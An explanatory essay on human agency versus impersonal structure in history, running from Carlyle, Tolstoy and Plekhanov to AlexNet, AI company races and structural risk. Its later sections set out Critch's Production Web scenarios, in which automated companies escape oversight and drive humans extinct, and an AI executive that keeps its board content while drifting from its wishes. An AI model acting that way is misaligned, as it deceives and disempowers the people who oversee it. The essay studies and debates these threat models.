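# Human choice and impersonal structure in explanations of how AI changes history

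## What does it mean to explain history by people's choices or by structure?

Explanations of how artificial intelligence (AI) changes history come in two broad kinds. The first is based on agency, the capacity of a person or organisation to act differently than it did and so change what happens. For example, a founder starts a company, a researcher backs an unpopular method, or a politician vetoes a bill. The second is based on structure, which means the incentives, resources, rules and technical possibilities that shape what any actor in a given position is likely to do. Historians and philosophers debated both kinds long before computers existed, mostly when explaining kings, generals and revolutions.

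Both kinds of explanation can apply to the event that set off the present boom in AI. In autumn 2012 a program called AlexNet won ImageNet, a yearly contest to name the object in a photograph, choosing from a thousand categories. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that adjusts its own settings using examples. Its five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

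One account of the win starts with Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student at the University of Toronto. He became convinced that a big enough network, trained on the contest's 1.2 million labelled pictures, would beat every other method. He persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to build it, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, backed them. Most computer vision specialists were working on something else at the time.

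On the structural account, somebody was going to do this soon, so the explanation hardly needs names. Nvidia was selling graphics cards to video-game players for around $500 each, and two of them could train the network in under a week. The contest gave every laboratory the same pictures and the same score to beat. A Swiss group that included Dan Cireșan and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already trained similar networks on graphics cards and won smaller image-recognition contests with them in 2011.

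Both accounts can be true, because they explain different things. Sutskever's bet explains why a team from Toronto won in 2012 with that particular program, while the cheap cards and the contest explain why a neural network would probably have won around then anyway. The structural account also depends on people's earlier choices. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had decided to build the picture collection when few others saw the use of it.

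### The classic positions

The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle made the most extreme case for explaining history by individuals in *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*, a series of lectures he began in May 1840. Carlyle held that the history of the world is at bottom the biography of great men. He compared ordinary times to dry fuel and the great man to the lightning that ignites it. He knew that others saw Luther as a product of his age who did little that a critic could not have done, but he replied that societies had often badly needed a great man and gone to ruin because none came.

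Carlyle compares the great man to lightning and his times to dry fuel waiting to be lit. Though the comparison is reverent, it contains a real argument that a period's need for a great man does not produce one. But Carlyle never asks whether someone else would have had the same effect a little later, and his comparison implies that even a great man needs the right conditions, since lightning does not start a fire in wet wood.

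In the second epilogue of *War and Peace*, an essay on historical method, Leo Tolstoy challenged the supposed link between great men and events. He described some men hauling a log, each with an opinion about where and how it should go. The result happens to match what one of them said, and afterwards it looks as if he gave the order. With enough opinions, one is bound to come roughly true. Tolstoy concluded that nobody had found the connection between the lives of a few men and the life of nations.

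The example of the men moving a log is a good warning that a lucky guesser can look like a commander in hindsight. But it does not show that there are no commanders. If the men had agreed beforehand to follow a foreman, a different foreman might have sent the log somewhere else. To tell the two cases apart, we have to ask what the men would have done if the speaker had kept quiet.

Karl Marx stood between these two. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte*, written in 1852, he discussed the coup by which Napoleon's nephew had seized power in France the previous December. He rejected the claim that the nation had simply been caught off guard, which left unexplained how three swindlers could take thirty-six million people captive without resistance. He wrote that "men make their own history" but in circumstances handed down from the past. Those circumstances included inherited ideas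 as well as economic conditions. In his account, for example, the revolutionaries of 1789 dressed up as Romans, and the French elected the nephew president in 1848 because they could not get his uncle out of their heads. People of many persuasions now quote Marx's line about men making their own history, perhaps because it leaves open how much of a given event is due to people and how much to circumstances.

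In *On the Role of the Individual in History*, the Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov tried to say how much individuals can change history. One of his cases was the Seven Years' War, in which the French king's mistress, Madame de Pompadour, kept an incompetent general named Soubise in command. France lost the war and its best colonies, and Plekhanov accepted that the king's private weakness had therefore altered the country's economic development. But he added that the same weakness in the king's cook would have had no historical significance. The king's weakness mattered because French society was organised in a way that let his mistress influence who commanded the army and gave an indignant public no means of removing Soubise.

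Plekhanov argued that if the leading figures of the French Revolution had died early, others would have filled their roles. If a falling brick had killed Robespierre in January 1793, someone else, perhaps a lesser man, would have taken his place, and his party would have fallen a few months earlier or later than it did. If a bullet had killed Napoleon in Italy in 1796, another general would have taken his place, because the French middle class wanted a general to restore order, and people had mentioned Moreau, Macdonald and Bernadotte for the job before Bonaparte. Plekhanov called Napoleon's apparent irreplaceability an optical illusion. Once Napoleon held the post, he kept every other ambitious general out of it, so their abilities never came to light, and posterity credits him with the power of the position.

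He concluded that individuals can change the particular features of events but not their general trend. He attributed that trend to the growth of society's productive forces, which puts him close to technological determinism, the family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and strongly shapes society.

The substitution argument is strongest on whether France would have had a military ruler, since the other candidates are on record. It is weaker on what a different ruler would have done. Plekhanov himself allowed that a more peaceful general might not have roused all of Europe against him, in which case the old royal family would never have returned, and Louis-Philippe might have come to the throne in 1820 or 1825 instead of 1830. So some of the Napoleonic Wars, with their millions of dead, count as a "feature" rather than part of the trend. Whether something counts as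 trend or feature depends on how coarsely one describes the outcome, and almost anything looks unavoidable if described coarsely enough.

In *The Hero in History* (1943), the American philosopher Sidney Hook thought Marxists had no right to assume a substitute would appear for a missing great figure. He recalled William James's teasing question to the sociologist Herbert Spencer: if Shakespeare had died in infancy, would another mother in Stratford have produced a duplicate? Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, had claimed that someone else would have taken Napoleon's place, and Hook asked what guaranteed this. Carlyle had made the same point, but with an appeal to Providence.

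Within months, a Marxist reply, *The Philosophy of History and Necessity* (A.A.B., 1943), granted that no logic could prove historical necessity and said that the proof lay in practice, in whether society had gone the way Marx said it would. That test is fair in principle, but because history has run only once, it cannot distinguish a necessary sequence from one that merely happened. A.A.B.'s better evidence came from the French historian Fustel de Coulanges, who found the agricultural features of the medieval manor already present in the Roman Empire, before the Germanic invasions that were supposed to have brought feudalism in. If an outcome was already forming before its alleged cause arrived, there is some reason to think it would have come without that cause. But this evidence concerns invasions and manors, and it does not carry over to Napoleon or Shakespeare.

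Hook's own proposal was to sort cases instead of looking for one law. The Spectator's *Analysis of the Hero* (1945), a review by Richard Rumbold, sets out the scheme with examples:

- Columbus had heroic qualities, but somebody else would have reached America without him.
- The emperor Constantine was "eventful". His conversion to Christianity changed history, but through the position he held and not through any greatness of his own.
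- Lenin was "event-making". He changed history because of what he was, by overcoming his own party's opposition to the October Revolution.

Hook's test case was Russia in 1917. He held that the February revolution, which removed the Tsar, was inevitable, while the October revolution depended on Lenin. He thought individuals were decisive in some conditions and nearly interchangeable in others. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Sidney Hook*, he thought they matter most when a society is at a crossroads. Rumbold complained that Hook's scheme leaves out thinkers such as Rousseau and Marx. That is a serious gap for a history of AI, because many of the candidates for greatness are researchers.

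### Structure as something people keep up

This section has so far treated structure as a setting in which people act. Two sociologists later argued that people also make structure by acting. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), Anthony Giddens defined structure as rules and resources, and held that it exists only so far as people draw on it when they act. Language was his standard illustration. A speaker relies on the rules of English to say anything, and by speaking unintentionally helps to keep those rules in use. Giddens used the term "duality of structure" to mean that rules are both the means and the result of action.

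If structure needs constant upkeep, people can also change it, but Giddens was vague about how. William Sewell Jr. tried to explain this in his 1992 article *A Theory of Structure*. He divided structure into schemas, the habits of thought and procedure that people carry from one situation to another, and resources, the things, people and skills that give somebody power. Each sustains the other. A factory is a resource because people know the routines of wage labour, and the routines last because factories pay. Sewell then listed reasons why structure is not reproduced perfectly. People live under several structures at once. They can apply a schema in a new setting, and for Sewell this ability is agency. They cannot foresee what resources an action will bring in, and the same resource can mean different things to different people.

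AlexNet fits his description well. Nvidia had designed its graphics cards to draw video games, and researchers put them to a new use as cheap machines for arithmetic. The Toronto team's entry in ImageNet also sustained one part of the existing structure while changing another. It helped to keep the contest going as the place where vision laboratories proved themselves, and its large margin of victory changed which methods laboratories brought the next year, when neural networks dominated the leading entries.

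The sociologist Margaret Archer objected that this view merges structure and action. If structure exists only in what people do, we can no longer ask how much each contributed. She proposed separating them by time. Other people's earlier actions produced the structure that constrains people today, and today's actions will change or preserve it for those who come later. That seems right for practical purposes. In 2012, Sutskever could take the graphics cards, the picture collection and the contest as given, although other people had made them.

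### Whether, when and in what form

Dates also help turn the dispute into one that evidence could bear on. "Did Napoleon matter?" is too broad to answer, but we can ask whether the outcome would have happened without him and, if so, when and in what form. Plekhanov expressed these questions in simple arithmetic. Suppose an event requires a sum of circumstances *S*, which includes one person's efforts, *a*. If that person does nothing, only *S* − *a* is left. If somebody else contributes an effort *b* equal to *a*, the event still happens on schedule. If nobody does, it happens later, less fully, or not at all.

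A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had some event or choice been different. It has to specify what replaces whatever it removes. If Constantine had never ruled, for example, the Roman Empire would have had another emperor, who might or might not have converted to Christianity. Many other navigators might have made Columbus's voyage if he hadn't. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing had a given person not done it.

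Contingency is the dependence of an outcome on events or choices that could easily have gone differently. It is broader than the influence of individuals because it also includes events such as a fever or a change in the weather. Plekhanov's example combines an individual's choices with a chance event. In 1761 Austrian and Russian armies had Frederick II of Prussia surrounded, but the Russian general Buturlin hesitated for twenty days and then withdrew most of his troops. A few months later the Russian empress died, which relieved Frederick again.

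Path dependence is the lasting influence of early events on later outcomes, even after their original causes are gone. Hook and A.A.B. disagreed about a possible case. Hook agreed with the historian Eduard Meyer that European politics and culture would have been profoundly different if the Persians had conquered the Greeks. A.A.B. replied that different politics would have meant a different economy too, so Hook would have to credit the Boulder Dam to a lucky Greek victory. A.A.B. thought this conclusion absurd, but it would follow if path dependence were strong enough. Whether the Greek victory's influence lasted that long is an empirical question.

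A person can change when a discovery is made even if others would eventually have made it anyway. Suppose a researcher is certain to make a discovery this year. Without her, rival laboratories would together have a 30% chance of making it each year until one succeeded, so the chance that it had been made after *n* years would be 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

| Years from the start | Chance with her | Chance without her | Difference she makes |
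|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 70 points |
| 3 | 100% | 66% | 34 points |
| 5 | 100% | 83% | 17 points |
| 10 | 100% | 97% | 3 points |

Suppose a scientist makes a discovery in one year, and without her, others would have had a 30% chance of making it each year. The average wait without her would have been 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years, so she brought the discovery forward by about 2.3 years on average. If it was a vaccine, having it that much sooner would save a great many lives. A historian looking back ten years later would still be nearly right to say that the discovery was coming anyway.

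The result depends heavily on the 30% figure, which nobody observes directly. Suppose the rivals were in the field only because they were following her lead, and without her their yearly chance would have been 5%. The discovery would then have only a 40% chance of being made within ten years without her, so she matters a good deal to whether it happens in that time. Much of the disagreement about how much a particular inventor or founder mattered is about how likely others were to succeed without that person.

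Her effect on the form of the discovery can last even as her effect on its date fades over time. Suppose the discovery can be built in two ways, open or secret, and whichever is built first becomes the permanent standard. She would choose open, while her rivals would choose open half the time. Without her, the chance of an open standard is 50% once the discovery is made and still 50% a century later, because path dependence locks in the first design. If later builders could switch designs, her effect on the form might fade too.

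In the case of AlexNet, a neural network would almost certainly have won a major vision contest without Sutskever. The win might have come a few months or a few years later, and the Swiss results of 2011 make the shorter delay more likely. What form events would have taken is harder to judge, because that includes who became famous and whom they went on to work for. Google bought the three researchers' new company in 2013, and Sutskever helped to found OpenAI in 2015.

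### Causes, robustness and fatalism

Causation, robustness and fatalism are separate claims about history. Causation is the claim that every event has causes. Robustness is the claim that a particular outcome would have come about under many different choices. Fatalism is the claim that choice is pointless because things will turn out the same whatever anyone does. People often confuse these claims when they hear that an outcome was coming anyway and conclude that nobody needed to act. Someone can believe that every event has causes and that many outcomes are robust, and have no reason to be a fatalist.

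Tolstoy argued that if human will were exempt from laws, a science of history would be impossible, just as astronomy would be if a free force moved the planets. Even if he was right, people's wills can still have effects, since a choice can have causes and also be a cause. The ancient Stoic Chrysippus faced the argument that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. He answered that calling the doctor may be part of how you are fated to recover. Plekhanov made the same point against critics of Marxism, who said that founding a party to bring about an inevitable revolution was like founding one to bring about an eclipse of the moon. He replied that human action is among the conditions of a revolution but not of an eclipse, so anyone who does nothing because a revolution is inevitable is overlooking part of what brings it about.

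Plekhanov added that believers in necessity have often been unusually energetic, and named the Puritans and the early followers of Mohammed. These hand-picked cases show only that the belief is compatible with effort. He conceded that it may weaken the will of those who oppose what is coming, though some will fight harder out of despair. In a 1988 essay, the philosopher W.H. Shaw judged Plekhanov's treatment of free will unsatisfactory but found him more insightful on how much individuals explain. The two problems are separate, because one can estimate what Europe would have looked like under General Moreau without deciding whether Napoleon's will was free.

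Having causes does not make an outcome robust either. Buturlin's dithering no doubt had causes in his character and his orders, but a bolder general in his place might have changed the history of Prussia. This is easy to miss in hindsight. Tolstoy observed that every action looks like a mixture of freedom and inevitability, and that the proportions shift with the point of view. Someone who knows that a man was drowning when he clutched at another and pulled him under will see little freedom in the act. A historian who has spent years studying the causes of a war may come to feel the same way about the war. That feeling reflects how much the historian knows, and it is poor evidence that different choices would have led to the same outcome.

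Robustness comes closest to fatalism, but it is a narrower claim, because an outcome can be robust to some choices and not to others. Saying that France would have had a military ruler without Napoleon means only that the outcome was robust to the removal of one man. Different choices by France's generals, politicians and soldiers could still have prevented it. The claim also leaves open when the ruler would have come, how many wars he would have started, and whether to blame the man who did take power. The British writers Isaiah Berlin and E.H. Carr later disagreed about the question of blame.

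Suppose ten men are hauling Tolstoy's log and six are enough to move it. If any one man lets go, the log will still move, so its movement doesn't depend on any single man's choice. But if five of them let go because each reasons that the log will move without him, it won't move.

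## How can competition produce an outcome that nobody chose?

A man who lets go of Tolstoy's log loses at most the goodwill of the other nine. Competition adds a penalty for letting go. If a company gives up a cheaper way of making its product, its customers move to rivals that still use it, so its managers may keep a method that they and all their rivals would be glad to see abandoned. Their separate choices produce a result that none of them chose. Historians of technology have argued for decades about how much of the past this pressure explains, and researchers who study the dangers of AI have taken up the argument more recently.

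### Do machines set the course?

Marx wrote that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, broke this claim into two questions. Does technology develop in a fixed order? And do the machines a society uses determine how its people live and work together?

Heilbroner thought the order in which technologies develop was largely fixed, at least for societies that want to develop productive technology. No society could reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He offered three signs of this. Inventors often make the same invention at about the same time. Technology makes few leaps, and nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700. Many scientists, he suggested, would also be willing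 to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead. He admitted that none of this was proof. The third sign is especially weak, since scientists may be willing to make predictions that turn out to be wrong.

His explanation of the order is more convincing than his evidence for it. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, but it was a toy. To build a useful one, James Watt and Matthew Boulton needed large iron cylinders accurate enough for a piston to fit, which were very hard to get. They also needed other industries that could adapt to the machine, and those industries took a long time to accumulate the necessary capital. Whoever the inventor is, an invention cannot come before the knowledge, skill and capital it requires. The essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written* applies much the same reasoning to AI.

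These constraints explain why a technology cannot come early, but they do not show that it must come once the conditions are in place. In one of Heilbroner's own examples, manufacturers in France, and later in England, introduced interchangeable parts, but the system failed to take root because government support and market demand were too weak. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

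Heilbroner was more cautious about whether machines settle how people live. A medieval craftsman could work at home and keep his own hours, while a steam-powered factory needed workers on site whenever the machinery was running. But the Soviet Union used much the same machinery as capitalist countries without having capitalists, so Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters, which counts against the claim, popular among engineers, that the typewriter brought women into offices. Heilbroner settled for what William James had called "soft determinism", in which technology strongly shapes the organisation of work and society also shapes technology.

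Heilbroner then explained why the stronger view is tempting. In a market economy, thousands of firms each decide whether to buy a machine by looking at prices, and nobody decides whether society should have it. The machine spreads anyway, and it looks like an outside force to the people whose lives it changes. Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism is a problem of a particular historical period in which people have set technical change loose but have only rudimentary means of controlling it. If he was right, determinism depends partly on institutions and would become less true if the public had more control over technology. The historian Merritt Roe Smith reprinted the article in the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994) and credited it with renewing the debate.

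### Choosing the snowmobile

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) asked at what point in the development of technology anybody makes a choice. Aristotle Onassis chose to build a fleet of supertankers, and his engineers chose the design. But when a tanker breaks up and covers a beach in oil, the wreck also results from decades of smaller decisions and adjustments, and the people who live near the beach don't remember being consulted.

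Winner's best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the Sevettijärvi region for fishing trips. The herders saw that it would let them round up the year's reindeer in a single operation, and they stopped herding on skis in winter, which had kept people and animals in close contact. The reindeer went wild and the herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups put too much strain on pregnant females. Families had to find cash for machines and fuel, and many sold their animals and gave up herding. Within a few years, a society of roughly equal people had clear winners and losers.

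The herders knew what they were doing when they bought snowmobiles, but they did not choose what followed, partly because each purchase changed the situation for everyone else. Once the reindeer were wild, only a well-organised group on snowmobiles could catch them, so a family that preferred skis could no longer herd in the old way. Pelto thought that neither technology nor culture was a sufficient explanation, and he stressed that herders differed greatly in how well they adapted. Their abilities affected who won and who lost, but it is much less clear that any one herder could have kept the reindeer tame.

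### The bicycle and the objection to determinism

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged the idea of a fixed path in a 1984 article whose main case was the bicycle. The fashionable model of the 1870s had an enormous front wheel, and the rider sat on top of it. Athletic young men saw it as fast and daring, while many women and older men saw it as dangerous. Because these groups disagreed about what the bicycle was for, they also disagreed about what would improve it. Pinch and Bijker called this "interpretive flexibility".

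Air-filled tyres show how such a disagreement could end. Their makers first offered them as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the tyres, until riders who used them started winning races. After that everyone could agree that air tyres were an improvement, though for different reasons. By the late 1890s the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle had become the standard design. Pinch and Bijker argued that nobody in the 1870s knew which design would win, or even what winning would mean, so it is a mistake to look back from the modern bicycle and see the high-wheeler as a clumsy step towards it. Their approach became known as social constructivism.

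The bicycle is good evidence against assuming that a design's eventual success was evident from the start. It is weaker evidence that a different design could have won, because the racers changed their minds about air tyres when they began to lose. They had chosen what to compete at, but after that, air tyres beat solid ones regardless of what anyone thought of them.

### Dafoe's reconciliation

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, tried to reconcile the two camps in 2015. He observed that scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as a term of abuse for views they wanted to dismiss, and he separated several claims that had become tangled together. He went through them again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers:

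- People can pursue political aims through technology. Paris has long straight boulevards partly because they helped cavalry reach riots quickly. Dafoe calls this technological politics.
- A technical system becomes harder to change as people sink money and expertise into it. An American city that has spread out around the car cannot easily acquire a dense centre that people can cross on foot. This is technological momentum, a form of path dependence.
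- People adopt one technology after another without foreseeing the effects, so society drifts on what Winner called a sea of unintended consequences.
- Some trends persist over very long periods and in many societies. Transport gets faster, for example, and civilisations use more energy.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. Technological politics even depends on agency: in the Paris example, somebody had to want cavalry in the streets. The claim about long-run trends leaves the least room for individuals, and it is the one Dafoe set out to explain.

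Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions tend to follow the scale at which they work. Those who study the meetings and quarrels behind a single invention usually conclude that people's ideas and decisions mattered most, while those who compare societies over centuries usually find something closer to determinism. He explained that different causes show up at different scales, and illustrated this with an imaginary science of waves. One group of scientists finds that wind makes ripples, and another that thrown rocks make splashes. A third scientist, who has travelled the world, reports that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss the tides just because they have never seen the moon touch the water.

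A theory that technology shapes history needs a mechanism, and Dafoe's is military and economic competition. A group can ignore a new technology or use it however it likes, but if another group uses it to become richer or better armed, the first will eventually have to adopt it too or lose its resources to the second. Dafoe offered this as a reply to opponents of determinism, who used to say that technology only opens a door and doesn't force anyone through it.

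The pressure exists even without constant war. A government that fears invasion may buy the new weapon before anyone attacks, just as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to find its flaws without crashing a plane. This helps explain why close-up histories miss the effect. The historian finds a minister who believes in modern industry, but the threat that made that belief influential may not appear in the minutes.

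Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa rulers, who held power for about 250 years, samurai stood at the top of society. The government brought gunsmiths together under its control and paid them to stop making guns. Japanese gunsmiths never entirely stopped making matchlocks, so Dafoe overstates the case when he says in the interview that Japan lost the technology, but the country did fall far behind Europe in weapons. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to demand trade, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. The regime fell within 15 years. The new government sent people abroad to learn Western industry, and a few decades later Japan was a great power.

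This is about as clear a case as history offers of outsiders ending a society's choice by force. It also shows how slowly competition can work, since the sea protected Japan for more than two centuries under an arrangement that competition would supposedly not allow. And competition forced Japan to acquire steamships and modern guns, but it did not dictate everything else about the new regime. The theory also risks circularity, because if we call whatever survived "fit", we can explain any outcome by selection. It makes a real claim only if we specify beforehand which features give an advantage, as someone in 1850 could have done with steam-powered warships.

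Dafoe grants that military competition has weakened in modern times, but notes that politicians can still push through reforms by warning that an adversary is getting ahead. He also thinks individuals can matter despite structural pressures. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind partly because the ideas and character of a few people can matter a great deal at pivotal moments, and he wanted to advise the people making the decisions.

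### A process that carries on whoever takes part

Competition between AI companies could work much faster than competition between nineteenth-century states. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) described processes that tend to continue whichever people, companies or machines carry out the steps. His first example is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also "agent-agnostic" because whoever is in front chooses the route, and that may be different people at different times. Critch adds that to keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else.

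He then tells a story about what he calls the Production Web. Someone publishes an algorithm that combines language and planning, and several companies use it to build software that assists managers. It turns out that the software can do nearly all of a manager's job. Companies that use it make deals faster, so the others fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years machines have replaced almost all the human workers, who receive generous payoffs.

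For a while everyone enjoys cheap goods. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose the paper trail. Company boards can no longer tell whether the machines are serving people or merely keeping them content. Nobody can win a case against the companies, because antitrust cases depend mainly on whether consumers benefit, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't, until humans die out.

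Critch retells the story with different actors and a different order of events, but people end up losing control in every version. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries loosen their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. A much faster version begins when a company releases free bargaining software to promote its new digital currency. Within six months, automated organisations built with the software have made deals with almost every major company, and some have begun building factories and mines.

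These variations illustrate an agent-agnostic process, but they are not evidence that the process is robust, because Critch wrote all of them and chose how they end. A version in which the stricter countries refuse to trade with the lax ones might have ended differently. The mechanism behind the stories, which Critch calls a control loop, could make the outcome robust. A thermostat is a simple control loop because it turns on the heating whenever the room gets too cold. Competition could correct departures from automation in a similar way. A company that automates slowly loses business until it speeds up or closes, whether its managers or its engineers were replaced first. Whether real competition is strong enough to do this depends on the industry, its customers and the law.

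Critch describes the cause of such a disaster in two ways. On the agent-focused description, many people and machines each played a significant part, and none was mainly responsible. The natural remedy is to make sure they all care strongly about keeping humans alive and in control. On the agent-agnostic description, competitive pressure to produce more led to processes that gradually excluded people. The remedy is to reduce that pressure and give companies more cooperative ways to deal with one another. Critch thinks both descriptions can be true of the same events, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, and he considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. He also thinks some agent-agnostic processes are good. One of his examples is Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal to have regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

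### Would aligned companies let this happen?

Other researchers replied in the comments that Critch had left out a crucial step. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI "aligned" with its owners, so that it reliably tries to do what they want, asked why the shareholders in the story fare so badly. He argued that a company run by aligned AI would also automate everything and produce as much as it could, but would do so to benefit its shareholders, who need air and water. If oxygen were running out, its AI chief executive would work as hard to secure oxygen as to secure electricity. Christiano concluded that the machines in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that this failure, rather than competition, causes the disaster.

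Critch replied by describing how a board might lose control one reasonable step at a time. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. But the meetings slow the company down, and rivals are holding fewer of them, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without asking. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to carry on anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach a deal. For Critch, alignment is a matter of degree, and small shortfalls can build up. If a system had a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right, its chance of getting a million independent decisions all right would be practically zero.

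Christiano was not persuaded. To him, an AI that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting away from what they really want was a central example of the misalignment he and his colleagues were trying to prevent. He also doubted that concern for human welfare would cost a company much. He estimated that if most investors saved 99% of their income and one saved only 95%, spending the rest on people, her share of the economy would fall by only about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

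Carl Shulman, another researcher, added that a few leading powers account for a large share of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI and computing industries, and that their governments can compel the companies within their borders. He argued that these governments would have every reason to reach an agreement if honest AI advisers warned them that everyone was about to die. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between cultures would end in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. These were personal judgements, and he gave no model to support them.

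The disagreement is largely about how much keeping people informed slows a company down. If an honest weekly report is enough, a board can require one without falling behind, and Christiano is probably right. If people need months to understand what their AI did in an afternoon, the boards that insist on understanding will fall behind, and good intentions in each company will not be enough. Even then, Christiano could say that better alignment research would make the checks faster. Critch accepts this, but he thinks companies already have strong reasons to do that research, and far weaker reasons to work out how to bargain with their rivals.

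### A game between two companies

A simple game shows when it matters who is in charge. Suppose two companies are each developing a powerful AI system and must choose whether to race or to go slowly and test more. For each outcome, the first number is how good it is for company A, and the second is how good it is for company B.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
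| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by going slowly. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by going slowly. Racing is therefore better for A by one point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had gone slowly.

A does better by racing even if it fully trusts B to go slowly. If *p* is the chance that B will go slowly, A can expect 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from going slowly and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, from racing, which is 1 more whatever the value of *p*. Any other leader of A who followed these payoffs would also race.

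A leader with different values could still go slowly, for instance if she thought racing was wrong and gave that more weight than one point. But her company would get 1 while its rival got 4, and her investors might soon replace her. If they did, selection would favour leaders who choose the higher payoff, which is Dafoe's mechanism within a single industry.

Now suppose the leaders come to believe that a rushed system could badly damage their own companies, and that they would gain more if they all went slowly.

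| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A should still race, because 2 is better than 1. But if B goes slowly, A should go slowly too. If *p* is the chance that B goes slowly, A can now expect 1 + 3*p* from going slowly and 2 + *p* from racing, so going slowly is better when *p* is more than 50%. A leader of A who thinks *p* is 60% expects 2.8 from going slowly and 2.6 from racing, so she goes slowly. If her successor faces the same payoffs but thinks *p* is only 40%, he expects 2.2 from going slowly and 2.4 from racing, so he races. The choice of leader can therefore change the outcome for both companies. Reputation, a private phone call or a believable public promise could also matter a great deal.

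The two games look alike from outside, because in both, companies may race while saying they would rather not. To tell the games apart, we would have to know whether a company would still race if it were sure its rivals would hold back. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will often disagree about this too, since the two tables differ partly in the danger to the company itself. Those who called for a slowdown in 2026 could succeed through reassurance alone in the second game, but in the first they would need to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make going slowly the better choice whatever the rival does.

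The game leaves out, among other things, that real companies meet repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation even with the first set of payoffs. Suppose each company goes slowly until the other races, and then races in every later round. Racing first gains a company one point now and loses it one point in every later round. If the chance of another round is always at least 50%, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so neither company does better by racing first. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing, which is hard when the work is secret. Cooperation would be harder still with more companies, because one racer could be enough to end it.

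Companies also choose how fast to race, not just whether to, and the strength of competition varies. Dafoe has suggested measuring competitive pressure by how much an extra unit of effort raises a competitor's chance of winning. A company far ahead of its rivals, or hopelessly behind them, gains little from extra effort, so it can be careful without losing much. The pressure is greatest when two companies are nearly level. A leader who gives up a large lead may therefore change the payoffs everyone faces afterwards, which tables with fixed payoffs can't show. The tables also treat each company as a single decision-maker, although its staff, investors and executives may want different things. And they omit everyone outside the two companies, including the people a rushed system might harm.

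### Structural risk

In a 2019 article, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe called dangers of this kind structural risks. They thought that people who worried about AI were relying too heavily on two other categories, misuse and accidents. In a case of misuse, someone uses AI to do harm, for example to run a fraud. In an accident, an AI system does something its makers did not intend. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, where a better-behaved user or a more careful engineer could have prevented it. Structural risks arise from how AI changes the incentives and relations between actors, and there may be no one at the last step whose better behavior or greater care could have prevented the harm.

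AI could weaken nuclear deterrence even if it works as intended and nobody uses it to attack. A country with missile submarines feels fairly safe because an enemy cannot find and destroy them all in a surprise attack. If AI became good enough at analysing data from undersea sensors to locate them, each government would have a reason to fear a first strike, and perhaps to launch its own missiles sooner in a crisis. Dafoe has also used the example of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, bomber fleets and climate change. It is hard to blame these on one careless or malicious person.

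Structure can also make accidents and misuse more likely, for example when a close race leads a company to cut back on testing. Structural risk therefore works better as a way of looking at causes than as a third category of disaster. Critch illustrates this with a story in which two countries build AI systems to detect attacks, and each promises to answer an attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. The malfunction was an accident that better engineering might have prevented, but it was fatal only because the countries distrusted each other and had no way to de-escalate. In another version, people rather than machines give the order to retaliate, and the result is the same. Critch criticizes Zwetsloot and Dafoe for paying too little attention to the control loops that keep such a situation going.

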